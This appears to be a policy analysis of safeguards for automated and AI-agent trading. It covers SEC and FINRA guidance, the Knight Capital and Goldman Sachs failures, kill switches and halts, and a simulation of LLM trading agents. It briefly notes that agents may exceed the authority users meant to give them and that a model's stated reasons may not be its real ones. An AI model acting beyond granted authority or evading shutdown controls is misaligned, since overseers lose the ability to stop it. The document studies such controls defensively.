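On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about trading by AI agents. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, and whether it had approved any of the new services. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses another company's agent, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades, making prices more volatile.

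The members asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported no public reply as of 13 August. The SEC may have answered privately, as agencies sometimes do. The post also notes that the letter came from the minority party and could not compel an answer.

The month before the letter, Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He also said that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. It is clear enough who is responsible when a broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood now does with an in-app option. It is much less clear when one company develops the agent, the customer connects it and the broker provides the account, because each could be said to have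 deployed it.

### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. In *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA reminds brokers that its existing rules, including the duty to have a supervisory system suited to the firm's business, apply to any technology. It warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee the agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict them.

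FINRA executive Greg Ruppert wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that trade execution was among the uses of AI agents that brokers were beginning to explore in January 2026. He wrote that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. The article created no new requirements.

FINRA's advice became more specific in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the suggested safeguards, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

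FINRA's advice on access fits an agent that summarises documents for a broker's staff, but it is hard to apply to a customer's agent at Robinhood, whose purpose is to reach a trading system. FINRA's other two suggestions, logs and shutdown authority, would suit both.

### Should the broker or the user answer for an agent?

The main argument for placing the duty on the broker is that the broker can stop an order. An agent can trade faster than its user can read notifications, while the broker's systems already have to check orders automatically. Under naked access, brokers were responsible for orders they had no means to stop. Robinhood's customers can approve each trade or disconnect the agent, but a customer who has turned off approvals may not notice a problem in time.

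A duty on the broker also gives regulators someone to hold to account. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2010 that an exchange needs a specific party to answer for each order, and that identifying who was behind the broker each time would be impractical. Identifying who is responsible for an agent's order would be harder, because the agent might combine one company's model, another company's software and the user's instructions.

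Intent is another difficulty. The Husch Blackwell lawyers note that the ban on spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them, assumes a person who can form that intent. A duty to maintain controls largely avoids this problem. The SEC found that Knight broke the market access rule "willfully", but in securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

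There are also reasons to leave losses with the user, who chooses the agent, gives it instructions and keeps any profit. People who manage their own brokerage accounts have always been free to make bad investments, and a broker often cannot tell a foolish trade from a deliberate gamble. If the broker had to cover the losses, users could take large risks at its expense. A broker that had to vet every agent might also allow only a few, or only its own. Users know their own aims better than anyone else does, and the SEC gave weight to similar knowledge when it let brokers hand some checks to the firm closest to the final customer.

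The two arguments are strongest for different kinds of loss. A user who tells an agent to buy risky shares should bear the loss when they fall. But if an agent sends the same order a thousand times in a minute, the broker can recognise the fault without knowing the user's aims, and it makes sense to require the broker to stop it. It is harder to say who should bear the loss when an agent misunderstands a request and buys the wrong company's shares once. The order looks normal to the broker, and the user may have given clear instructions. The developer may be the only party able to prevent the same mistake in future, but a contract between a broker and its customer places no duty on the developer.

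## Stopping a system that is misbehaving: alerts, automatic halts and kill switches

Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions when the market opened on 1 August 2012, but SMARS kept trading for about 45 minutes. If they had disconnected it after five minutes, the loss would have been about $50 million instead of more than $450 million, assuming the positions grew evenly. A firm whose checks have missed the first bad orders can still limit the damage by halting the system that sends them. Some halts are automatic, while others need a person to use a kill switch, which stops a system from sending new orders and, where possible, cancels outstanding ones.

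### Why nobody disconnected Knight's router

Knight watched its positions on a tool called PMON, which showed trades only after they happened. The SEC found that PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limit for each account. Anyone looking at the account that collected the unwanted shares had to remember that its limit was $2 million. PMON also fell behind in heavy trading, and it could not stop orders.

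An alert would have added little, because senior staff saw the problem at the opening without one. The missing limits can't have mattered much once the positions were hundreds of times too large. The delays probably did more harm, since they made the reports inaccurate just when staff needed to know how fast the positions were growing. But even with a perfect screen, someone would still have had to decide what to do, and Knight had no procedure for that decision.

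Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router, SMARS, stayed connected. Halting SMARS first would have let them search without losing about $10 million a minute, but they may not have known which system to halt. The account where the unwanted positions were building up also held positions from other sources, so the only sure way to stop the growth was to disconnect all of Knight's trading systems, which handled about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. SMARS handled roughly one percent. If PMON, Knight's position monitor, had shown which system created each position, staff could have halted SMARS alone.

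The SEC concluded that Knight needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel" on when to disconnect a faulty system. Under such guidance, a technician might disconnect the routers, without asking anyone, when an account passes ten times its limit. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached this point in about eight seconds, so only a program could have reacted in time. Knight already had an automatic loss limit for a single trading group, but SMARS had no equivalent.

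### What should trigger a halt

A loss limit works whatever the cause of the fault, but it triggers only after the firm has lost money. It also needs correct prices, which the firm may not have when trading is chaotic. Other triggers respond to signs of a fault before the losses build up.

FIA recommends a limit on repeated executions. The software counts how many times an order or strategy trades and returns to the market without anyone intervening, and disables that order or strategy at a set number. Power Peg made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order on average, or about seven a second. A limit of 1,000 would have stopped it in under two and a half minutes, with losses of roughly $25 million. A much lower limit would have interfered with ordinary business, because a router that fills an order for 100,000 shares in lots of 100 needs 1,000 trades. FIA wants the firm that runs the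 strategy to set the number, since a broker or an exchange would not know what is normal for it.

Another trigger is implausible market data. The software blocks orders and alerts staff if the last price is too old or too far from earlier prices. This would guard against accidents like Knight's in October 2011, when a desk quoted real prices based on test data, though realistic test data might pass the check.

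People can recognise faults that no one wrote a rule for, but they are slow, and halting a profitable system by mistake can be embarrassing as well as expensive. FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests it may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate checks. That is reasonable in principle, but a kill switch is most useful to a firm that is wrong about its other controls, as Knight was when it certified them and Citigroup was when a software bug switched off its duplicate test.

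FIA also recommends that a kill switch be able to stop one trading system at a time. Staff will hesitate less to use a switch that stops one router than one that stops the whole firm.

### Blocking new orders and cancelling old ones

A halt that only blocks new orders leaves the old ones in the market. Suppose a faulty program has 5,000 unfilled buy orders when staff stop it. If the price then falls, sellers may fill all 5,000, and the firm's position will keep growing even though the program has stopped sending orders.

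Disconnecting a trading program does not by itself cancel its outstanding orders, because the exchange holds them. Many exchanges offer a service called cancel-on-disconnect, which tries to cancel a firm's orders when its connection fails. FIA thinks the service should be optional, since cancelling can add risk. For example, a market maker might have a standing order to sell shares it holds if the price falls, and a brief network fault would cancel that protection. A customer who trades through a broker's systems usually gets no such service and has to ask the broker to cancel the orders.

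Staff also need a way to cancel orders that doesn't depend on the faulty system. FIA recommends that exchanges provide one. It also recommends that message-rate limits never reject cancellations, because a limit meant to contain a runaway program could otherwise prevent staff from withdrawing its orders.

The European Union legally requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, under a technical standard known as RTS 6 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). The US market access rule does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC still faulted Knight for having no procedures to halt SMARS.

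The European requirement is more definite, but it covers only the ability to cancel orders. Knight's staff would have had a way to cancel them, but would still have had to decide to use it. The requirement also does nothing about completed trades.

AI agents that make payments have a similar gap. Switching off an agent does not cancel a payment it has already signed. Someone can still submit that payment, so the owner may also have to freeze or empty the wallet.

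### What a halt costs when positions are open

If Knight had stopped SMARS after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions. A halt keeps such positions from growing, but their value continues to change. The firm can sell quickly and push prices down, or sell slowly and risk a fall in the meantime.

Halting trading can even make a healthy position riskier. A market maker that has just bought shares may plan to sell them within seconds, and a complete block leaves it holding them. FIA therefore allows for kill switches that accept only orders that reduce risk.

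This works only if the firm knows what it holds. SMARS had no record that Power Peg's orders were complete, so a filter that relied on the router's count would have let more of them through. A safer filter uses independent records, such as the drop copy, which is a report of a firm's trades that an exchange sends almost immediately. Firms can also compare the drop copy with their own records throughout the day and treat a mismatch as an early sign of trouble.

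### Goldman Sachs and the halts that staff lifted

Goldman Sachs had automatic halts that worked, but its staff could remove them. On 19 August 2013 the bank switched to new software that matched its own offers to trade options (rights to buy or sell shares at a set price) with customers' orders. The offers were conditional and should have stayed inside the bank until they were matched. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. The next morning, before the market opened, Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in less than an hour.

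Goldman's price checks were much looser before the opening than during normal hours. The SEC found that the normal-hours settings would have caught thousands of the orders. Knight's price limit had a similar gap before the opening.

The bank also had what it called circuit breakers, which shut off outgoing orders when the message rate passed a set level. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* says that the breakers shut off orders repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes afterwards, and that an employee lifted the blocks each time.

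The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told the unit about the new software and that the employee did not get the options traders' authorisation to lift the blocks. The Star's *goldman settles sec charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that the employee believed they had the authority and that no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policy on the circuit breakers and that the responsible staff did not fully understand it.

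Someone who did not know about the new software might have mistaken a burst of orders for a busy morning and seen the block as a nuisance. The circuit breakers had the same weakness as a dismissible warning, because one person could remove them without finding out why they had triggered.

Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began to cancel those it had sent, but did not cancel them all in time. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, covering 150 million shares. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the options exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, which reduced the loss to about $38 million. Knight got no such relief on most of its trades. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

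The case suggests that restarting should be harder than halting. FIA recommends that only an authorised person re-enable a strategy that has reached its limit on repeated executions, and that a trader be unable to override a kill switch the broker has used. A firm could also require a second person's approval and a written explanation of the cause. These steps prolong the halt even after a false alarm, so someone with the authority to restart the system has to be on duty whenever it runs.

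The SEC also found a weakness unrelated to the accident. Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, had no automatic way to stop orders that exceeded its capital threshold, and for several months left some business units out of the calculation. A firm accumulating positions at Knight's pace would add about $4.4 billion between calculations.

### Why an exchange's pause is not a substitute

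Exchanges have their own halts, also called circuit breakers. When a stock's price or the whole market moves too far, the exchange temporarily stops everyone from trading it.

US exchanges adopted rules for market-wide halts in October 1988. The aim was to give buyers and sellers time to find a balance, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2011). A New York Stock Exchange filing with the SEC explains that the halts cover shares and options together so that traders can't escape a halt in one by moving to the other. After the flash crash of 2010, the exchanges added a five-minute pause for any single stock that traded outside a set percentage range. A notice reproduced by Justia (2013) describes the replacement for this pause, Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a moving band around the recent price and can also lead to a pause.

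These halts protect market prices and are poorly suited to stopping one faulty program. Knight's router would have paused only in the stocks that moved sharply and kept trading the others. A market-wide halt was unlikely because Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, so they had little effect on the overall market. An unfixed program can also start trading again when a pause ends.

FIA argues that exchanges should interrupt trading sparingly, because a pause also stops people who are responding to real news. A firm's own halt stops only one program, in every stock it trades, and everyone else can keep trading.

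### Trading agents without a brake

Wang and Saxena looked for halts of either kind in 15 designs for AI trading agents from academic papers. None of the designs described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, a decision took more than four minutes even in the fastest configuration. At Knight's pace, a firm would add almost $600 million of positions in that time. The model may also be the faulty part, in which case its decision about whether to stop would be unreliable.

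Researchers had released working code for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level) outside the model. The QuantAgent paper described a stop-loss that was missing from its code. But all seven are research prototypes that cannot send an order to a broker, so this is weak evidence about the agents that customers use. The finding matters mainly to developers who connect such code to a brokerage account, because they will have to add the limits themselves.

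Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. Because the figure combines the two, it doesn't show how many banks lacked a kill switch.

### A simulated market of 400 agents

To estimate what the missing halts could cost, Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. In each description, the model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Some descriptions included a false news report about the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position.

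When only the price changed, Luna never traded, Gemini often bought after a fall, and DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if it was already losing money.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one share with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and chose what to do every four minutes, based on the probabilities measured for its model. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Ten minutes into each run, the researchers introduced a false report, a moderate sale by an outside seller, or a large sale modelled on the 2010 flash crash. The table gives the largest fall in price, averaged across runs, with 400 agents that traded as DeepSeek did.

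| Controls | False report | Moderate sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss and position limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The agents nearly doubled the fall after the large sale, from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, the worst result of the three models. The fall was 10.8 percent with Gemini and stayed at 9.2 percent with Luna because Luna did not react to prices. The false report caused a fall of more than 9 percent with each model.

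The exchange pause in the simulation imitated Limit Up-Limit Down. It kept the price within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes and stopped trading if the price stayed at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. After the false report, the pause did not start in any of 300 runs, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. After the large sale, it started about twice per run and reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

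The other controls worked outside the model. If prices fell unusually sharply within one minute, the freeze blocked the agents' orders for ten minutes. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. The loss limit alone was less effective against the false report, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

Stopping an agent had a very different effect from selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price, which triggered more stop-losses and lowered it further. A stop-loss may be sensible for one investor, but hundreds of investors with the same threshold can ruin each other.

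The freeze also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still contained the crashes.

### How far to trust the simulation

The simulated market makes waiting look safer than it is. The share has a known value, and traders are always ready to buy below it, so the price recovers within minutes and an agent that holds on does well. Wang and Saxena also tested an 8 percent drop in the value itself, and investors again did better with the halts. But even then the price settled at a known new level, whereas a halted agent in a real market might hold a stock that keeps falling.

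The agents were also unusually alike. They all held the same stock and made decisions at the same interval. When the interval varied between agents from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash of at least 5 percent in only 13 percent of runs with a false report, but 600 agents caused one in 97 percent. The market was fairly thin too, since selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 percent. Crashing a market five times as deep took more agents, but 1,500 were enough, or about 1 percent of the agentic trading accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026.

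The evidence that the controls help is stronger than the evidence for the size of the crashes. In 15 versions of the market, the freeze and limits together kept the largest fall within about one percentage point of what it was without agents. But every simulated agent had the controls, so the results do not show how well they would work if only some brokers adopted them.

### The Bank of England on halts for AI

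The Bank of England has begun to consider market-wide halts for AI. Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change*, a speech given on the Bank's behalf in June, that agents might react alike to the same trigger and make a stressed market more volatile. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of agents cause this. Breeden said the work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

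Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. Breeden said that trading firms mostly still used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything an agent does, which is a reason to make at least some halts automatic.

By September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and asked for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA. Of the firms that completed the full survey,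 80 percent used agents to support decisions under human control, 46 percent used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy.

A market-wide halt could stop all trading, as the existing circuit breakers do, or only trading by AI agents. The narrower halt would let people keep buying while the agents were stopped, much as the value traders did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. But exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, and an order from a customer's agent can look exactly like one from the customer.

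## How well the controls have worked in securities markets

The best evidence that pre-trade checks work would be a record of the mistaken orders they stopped, with an estimate of what each would have cost. Accident rates for brokers with strict and loose limits would also help. Neither kind of data is public. A broker that stops a $100 million mistake has little reason to tell its customers about it. Researchers and regulators have had to measure other things, such as trading costs before and after a deadline or the quality of a firm's records.

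### Trading costs after the ban on naked access

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the rule's final deadline, 30 November 2011, when brokers had to start checking orders against credit and capital thresholds. They compared the two months before and the two months after in 120 US stocks, divided equally among large, medium and small companies. The *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* reports about 24 percent fewer quotes and 15 percent fewer trades after the deadline, adjusted for changes in each stock's price and volatility.

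Trading nevertheless became slightly cheaper, as measured by the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. This gap averaged $6.71 on a $10,000 purchase and fell by about 40 cents after the deadline. More shares were also available at the best quoted prices than before.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the saving to the small delay the checks added to each order. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $20.01 when the price jumps to $20.05 on another exchange. A very fast trader can buy at $20.01 before the market maker changes the offer, and market makers charge everyone a little more to cover such losses. The checks slowed some fast traders and drove some of their strategies out of the market. The share of trades that hit a quote within about 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by roughly 2 percentage points. Market makers'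 margins did not change, so the whole saving went to the people who traded with them.

In November 2011, Adam Afshar, who ran the trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned that the rule could produce "a two-tier market" of fast brokers and slower customers, Markets Media reported. He was right that the checks would slow some traders, but these trading costs do not show the "significant damage" he thought possible.

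The researchers made a good effort to rule out other causes. They repeated the analysis around 30 November 2012 and found no significant change, so the time of year is an unlikely explanation. They also matched 80 of the US stocks with Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States. Daily quotes in the US stocks fell by about 18,500, against an average of 46,400, while quotes in the Canadian stocks rose. This comparison is rougher because they had only daily data for Canada and found no good matches for the largest US companies.

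The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. One measure of market makers' losses to fast traders is how far the price moves against them in the second after a trade. When the researchers allowed for the change at the same time of year in 2012, the improvement in this measure fell by about half, but the improvement measured 15 seconds after a trade hardly shrank.

None of these results concern accidents. The benefit came from the delay, and a pause that checked nothing might have produced it too. The checks most relevant to a mistaken order, on price, size and duplicates, had become compulsory in July 2011, and the researchers found no similar improvement around that date. They also measured the effect of a deadline rather than of compliance. Knight, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, went through the whole period without the automatic firm-wide block the deadline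 required.

The study is more useful as an answer to the rule's critics. Some firms had told the SEC that independent checks would ruin certain kinds of business, and for a few strategies they may have been right. But the study found that other investors paid less to trade after the rule took effect, so the checks don't need to prevent many accidents to justify the delay they add to orders.

### What regulators have found at firms

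Regulators can examine a firm's internal controls, which academics can rarely do. The most favourable of their recent reviews is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. They also introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

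The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. Others left parts of the European standard RTS 6 out of their yearly self-assessments. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations, or formal assurances, to make sure that two of the firms improved.

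This is encouraging, but the FCA worked from the firms' self-assessments, other documents, data and meetings, and did not describe testing the controls with faulty orders. Knight's compliance staff had also gone through a list of controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The FCA chose only firms that trade for themselves, so its findings do not extend to banks such as Citigroup that handle customers' orders.

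Citigroup's mistaken basket order caused a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. In response, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined pre-trade controls in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) summarises the findings without figures. Most investment firms had built the controls into their trading, but they ran them in ways that were "often divergent and not always robust".

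ESMA's 2026 advice to firms is not binding, but it suggests what regulators had seen some firms get wrong. Under the advice, a block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get around one by splitting the order. Limits on child orders are not enough on their own. A firm should also compare the running total of the child orders with the size of the parent order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, as Knight's router did in 2012.

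In the United States, FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists faults in brokers' controls under the market access rule. Some brokers exempted certain types of order from their price checks, including some orders for the closing auction. Others ran separate controls on different connections to the market and never added up one customer's messages across them. Some let an exchange or other venue set their financial limits. Some could not show which systems they had covered in their annual review.

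FINRA had already criticised many of these faults in 2022, including unreasonable limits, undocumented changes to limits and heavy reliance on outside suppliers. Some brokers then "were not sure what their thresholds were". But FINRA does not say how many brokers it examined or how many had each fault, and it repeats some of its wording almost exactly from one report to the next. The lists are therefore good evidence that some brokers still make these mistakes, but they do not reliably show whether the mistakes are becoming rarer.

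### Comparison with 2012

In 2012, the Chicago Fed examined how many firms had lost control of an algorithm, which the later reviews do not cover. Among those it interviewed, two of the four clearing brokers (brokers that settle trades) and two thirds of the firms that traded their own money had done so at least once, and every exchange had experienced such an incident. The researchers had expected fewer, and they found no clear pattern in the causes.

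They also found that checks were often missing. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems used fewer checks on some strategies to save time. A few firms could alter old code and start trading with it within minutes. Some brokers did no checks themselves and relied on the exchange to catch bad orders. One exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up a position.

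The firms in the FCA's review had much better controls than those in the Chicago Fed's study. Some of the difference is probably real progress, since regulators now require many of the checks that firms left out in 2012. But some may reflect differences between the studies. The Chicago Fed interviewed brokers, exchanges and software suppliers as well as trading firms, and mostly covered US rather than UK markets. Firms may also admit more to a researcher than to a regulator that can punish them.

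The table sets faults from the accidents beside similar ones in the reviews.

| Fault | In an accident | In a review |
|---|---|---|
| Limits too high for the business | Merrill Lynch, 2011 to 2014 | FINRA, 2022 and 2025 |
| Some orders or strategies exempt from checks | Knight, 2012 | Chicago Fed, 2012; FINRA, 2025 |
| Changed limits that nobody reviews or reverses | Citigroup, 2020 to 2022 | FINRA, 2022 and 2025 |
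| Poor testing of software before use | Knight, 2005 and 2012 | Chicago Fed, 2012; FCA, 2025 |
| Reliance on an exchange's limits | None of these cases | Chicago Fed, 2012; FINRA, 2025 |

Most of these faults arise after a firm has bought or built its checks, so a review that confirms only that the checks exist will miss them. A limit that suited the business one year can be far too high the next, and a temporary change can become permanent because nobody is responsible for reversing it. ESMA warns that small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a major change that no one has tested.

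### Penalties under the rule

Enforcement cases show how controls fail, because investigators reconstruct what each control did. Under the market access rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, Goldman Sachs $7 million in 2015 and Merrill Lynch $12.5 million in 2016. The SEC has brought other cases under the rule, but these three are useful to compare because each followed a serious disruption. All three firms had some limits, but Knight had not connected its limits to order entry, a Goldman employee lifted the automatic blocks, and Merrill had set its limits too high to stop much.

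The failures in these cases happened between 2011 and 2014, when the rule was new, so they are weak evidence about brokers' controls today. Citigroup's 2022 accident is more recent, but it happened in London under different rules. The number of cases also doesn't measure how often controls fail, because regulators tend to investigate after something has visibly gone wrong. A year without penalties could mean that brokers had good controls, that they were lucky, or that the regulator had other priorities.

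The fines were small compared with the losses the accidents could cause. Goldman's penalty was about 18 percent of its loss, and Knight's was a far smaller share. A broker deciding how much to spend on controls in 2013 had more to fear from an accident like Knight's than from an SEC fine. Fines matter more when a firm's mistakes mainly hurt other people. Merrill's orders repeatedly disrupted prices for everyone trading the affected stocks, and the firm kept its high limits through at least some of those disruptions.

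UK regulators have since imposed heavier penalties. Citigroup's two fines for its 2022 accident came to £61.6 million, more than the $48 million it lost on the trades.

### What the rule costs

The SEC must regularly estimate how much work its rules create. In July 2025, it expected 500 brokers to spend an average of 160 hours a year each on the market access rule, at about $448 an hour, plus $20,500 each on outside hardware and software (PRIA, *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping*, 2025).

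| Yearly cost | Per broker | All 500 brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $71,700 | $35.8 million |
| Hardware and software | $20,500 | $10.25 million |
| Total | $92,200 | $46.1 million |

At this rate, Knight's trading loss of $457.6 million equals almost ten years of the rule's costs. The rule would seem worthwhile if it prevented one such loss every decade.

This comparison leaves out a lot on both sides. Much of Knight's loss was a gain for the traders who sold to it at high prices or bought from it at low ones, so the cost to the economy was smaller than the cost to Knight. But for over a week, large investors paid more to trade the affected stocks, and a broker's collapse can harm its customers and lenders. The SEC's figures also exclude the business that brokers lose when a check blocks a legitimate order.

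The SEC's estimate of 160 hours may be too low for large firms. That is four weeks' work for one person, and a broker like Merrill Lynch has to set limits for many desks, review them and document the results. The law firm Cadwalader predicted in 2010 that the controls would cost more than the SEC expected. Figures for what brokers actually spent, rather than another SEC estimate, could settle whether Cadwalader was right.

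The SEC counted 1,295 brokers with market access when it proposed the rule in 2010. If the two counts use the same definition, well over half of those brokers have since merged, closed or given up their access. Such a change in the industry might affect the number of accidents whether or not the rule works.

### Fourteen years without another Knight

Since August 2012, no US broker is publicly known to have had a loss from runaway orders comparable to Knight's. This is weaker evidence for the controls than it may seem, because such large losses are rare anyway.

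If controls had not improved and losses like Knight's happened at random once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in 14 years would still be about one in four. At an average of once every five years, the chance would be about 6 percent. The absence of such losses therefore makes it unlikely that they would be very frequent without improved controls, but it can't show that they have become less frequent.

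Counting losses only from the day after the accident is also misleading, because the rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. In the roughly 15 years since the first deadline in July 2011, there has been one loss of this size, at Knight, whose own review had concluded that it complied with the rule.

The accident at a US broker most similar to Knight's happened at Goldman Sachs a year later. Goldman avoided a much larger loss only because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of its trades. Counting only large losses would make Goldman's controls look successful, although they failed to stop the orders.

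Since 2012, exchanges have also introduced price bands that limit how far a faulty program can push a stock, and FINRA has tightened its oversight of trading algorithms. Trading firms saw Knight nearly collapse, which gave them good reason to improve their testing even without the market access rule.

Individual accidents offer more direct evidence that checks can work. In 2022, Citigroup's hard blocks refused more than half of a basket of trades entered by mistake at its London desk. The New York desk had a limit on whole baskets that would have stopped the rest, but London did not. The public knows about the refusals only because the rest of the basket reached the market and caused a crash. If London had used the same limit, no account of the checks working would have been published.

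### Records that could separate the causes

ESMA now expects firms to count how often each of their controls triggers and to use the counts when they review their limits. Publishing these counts would help, but most refused orders are probably good ones that exceeded a limit, so firms would also need to record which refusals caught a real mistake. They could then measure mistaken orders as a share of all orders at each stage and see where that share fell.

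| If the improvement came from | Mistaken orders reaching the firm's checks | Mistaken orders leaving the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Better testing of software | Fewer | Fewer |
| Better pre-trade checks | About the same | Fewer |
| Better exchange controls | About the same | About the same, but exchanges stop more of them or limit the damage |

Fear of ruin is harder to isolate because it could lead a firm to improve its testing and its checks at the same time. Timing would help, since an improvement that began with the 2011 deadlines would suggest that the rule was the cause, rather than Knight's loss, which would be the likelier cause of one that began in the autumn of 2012. Researchers could also look at futures trading, which the SEC's rule does not cover. The comparison would be imperfect because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, adopted its own risk-management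 rules in April 2012.

Exchanges already have some of the necessary data in their records of requests to cancel erroneous trades. The SEC cited two years of Nasdaq figures in 2010, but a longer series is needed. The number of requests Nasdaq granted fell by 60 percent from 2008 to 2009, before the SEC had proposed the rule, so simply comparing 2008 with 2012 could make that earlier decline look like an effect of the rule. The records would be more useful if they also gave the cause of each error and the broker responsible.

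Regulators could get an answer sooner by testing the controls. They could send deliberately faulty orders to a copy of each broker's system that is disconnected from the market, and record which orders it refused. FINRA already recommends that brokers confirm that their hard blocks trigger and check whether their limits would stop, for example, a very large order in a thinly traded stock. If every broker ran the same tests, FINRA could publish the share of brokers that failed each test without naming any firm.

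## How far the template carries over to AI agents

The evidence that pre-trade checks prevent accidents is incomplete, but any program's spending can be checked against a limit in the same way. A broker's system refuses an order that would take a customer past a $5 million limit, whether a person, a simple program or a language model sent it. This makes the market access rule an attractive template for AI agents, but the rule also depends on features of share trading that are partly or wholly missing when an agent books a hotel or rents a server.

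### The case for copying the rule

A spending limit works even if its designer doesn't understand the agent. Nobody can fully predict what a language model will do, and its stated reasons for a choice may not be the real ones. A cap doesn't depend on those reasons because it only compares spending with the limit. This check takes very little computation and can stop faults that nobody foresaw. Knight's staff weren't thinking about Power Peg in 2012, but a capital threshold connected to order entry would have stopped it.

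The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for this kind of control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (which has no connection with Knight Capital). They think people can keep AI under control as a tool, largely with methods engineers already use elsewhere. They think it is a mistake to rely mainly on training the model to behave well, or on having a person approve every action. They expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them, or that the product would lose to a less safe competitor. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings with one click fits the first prediction.

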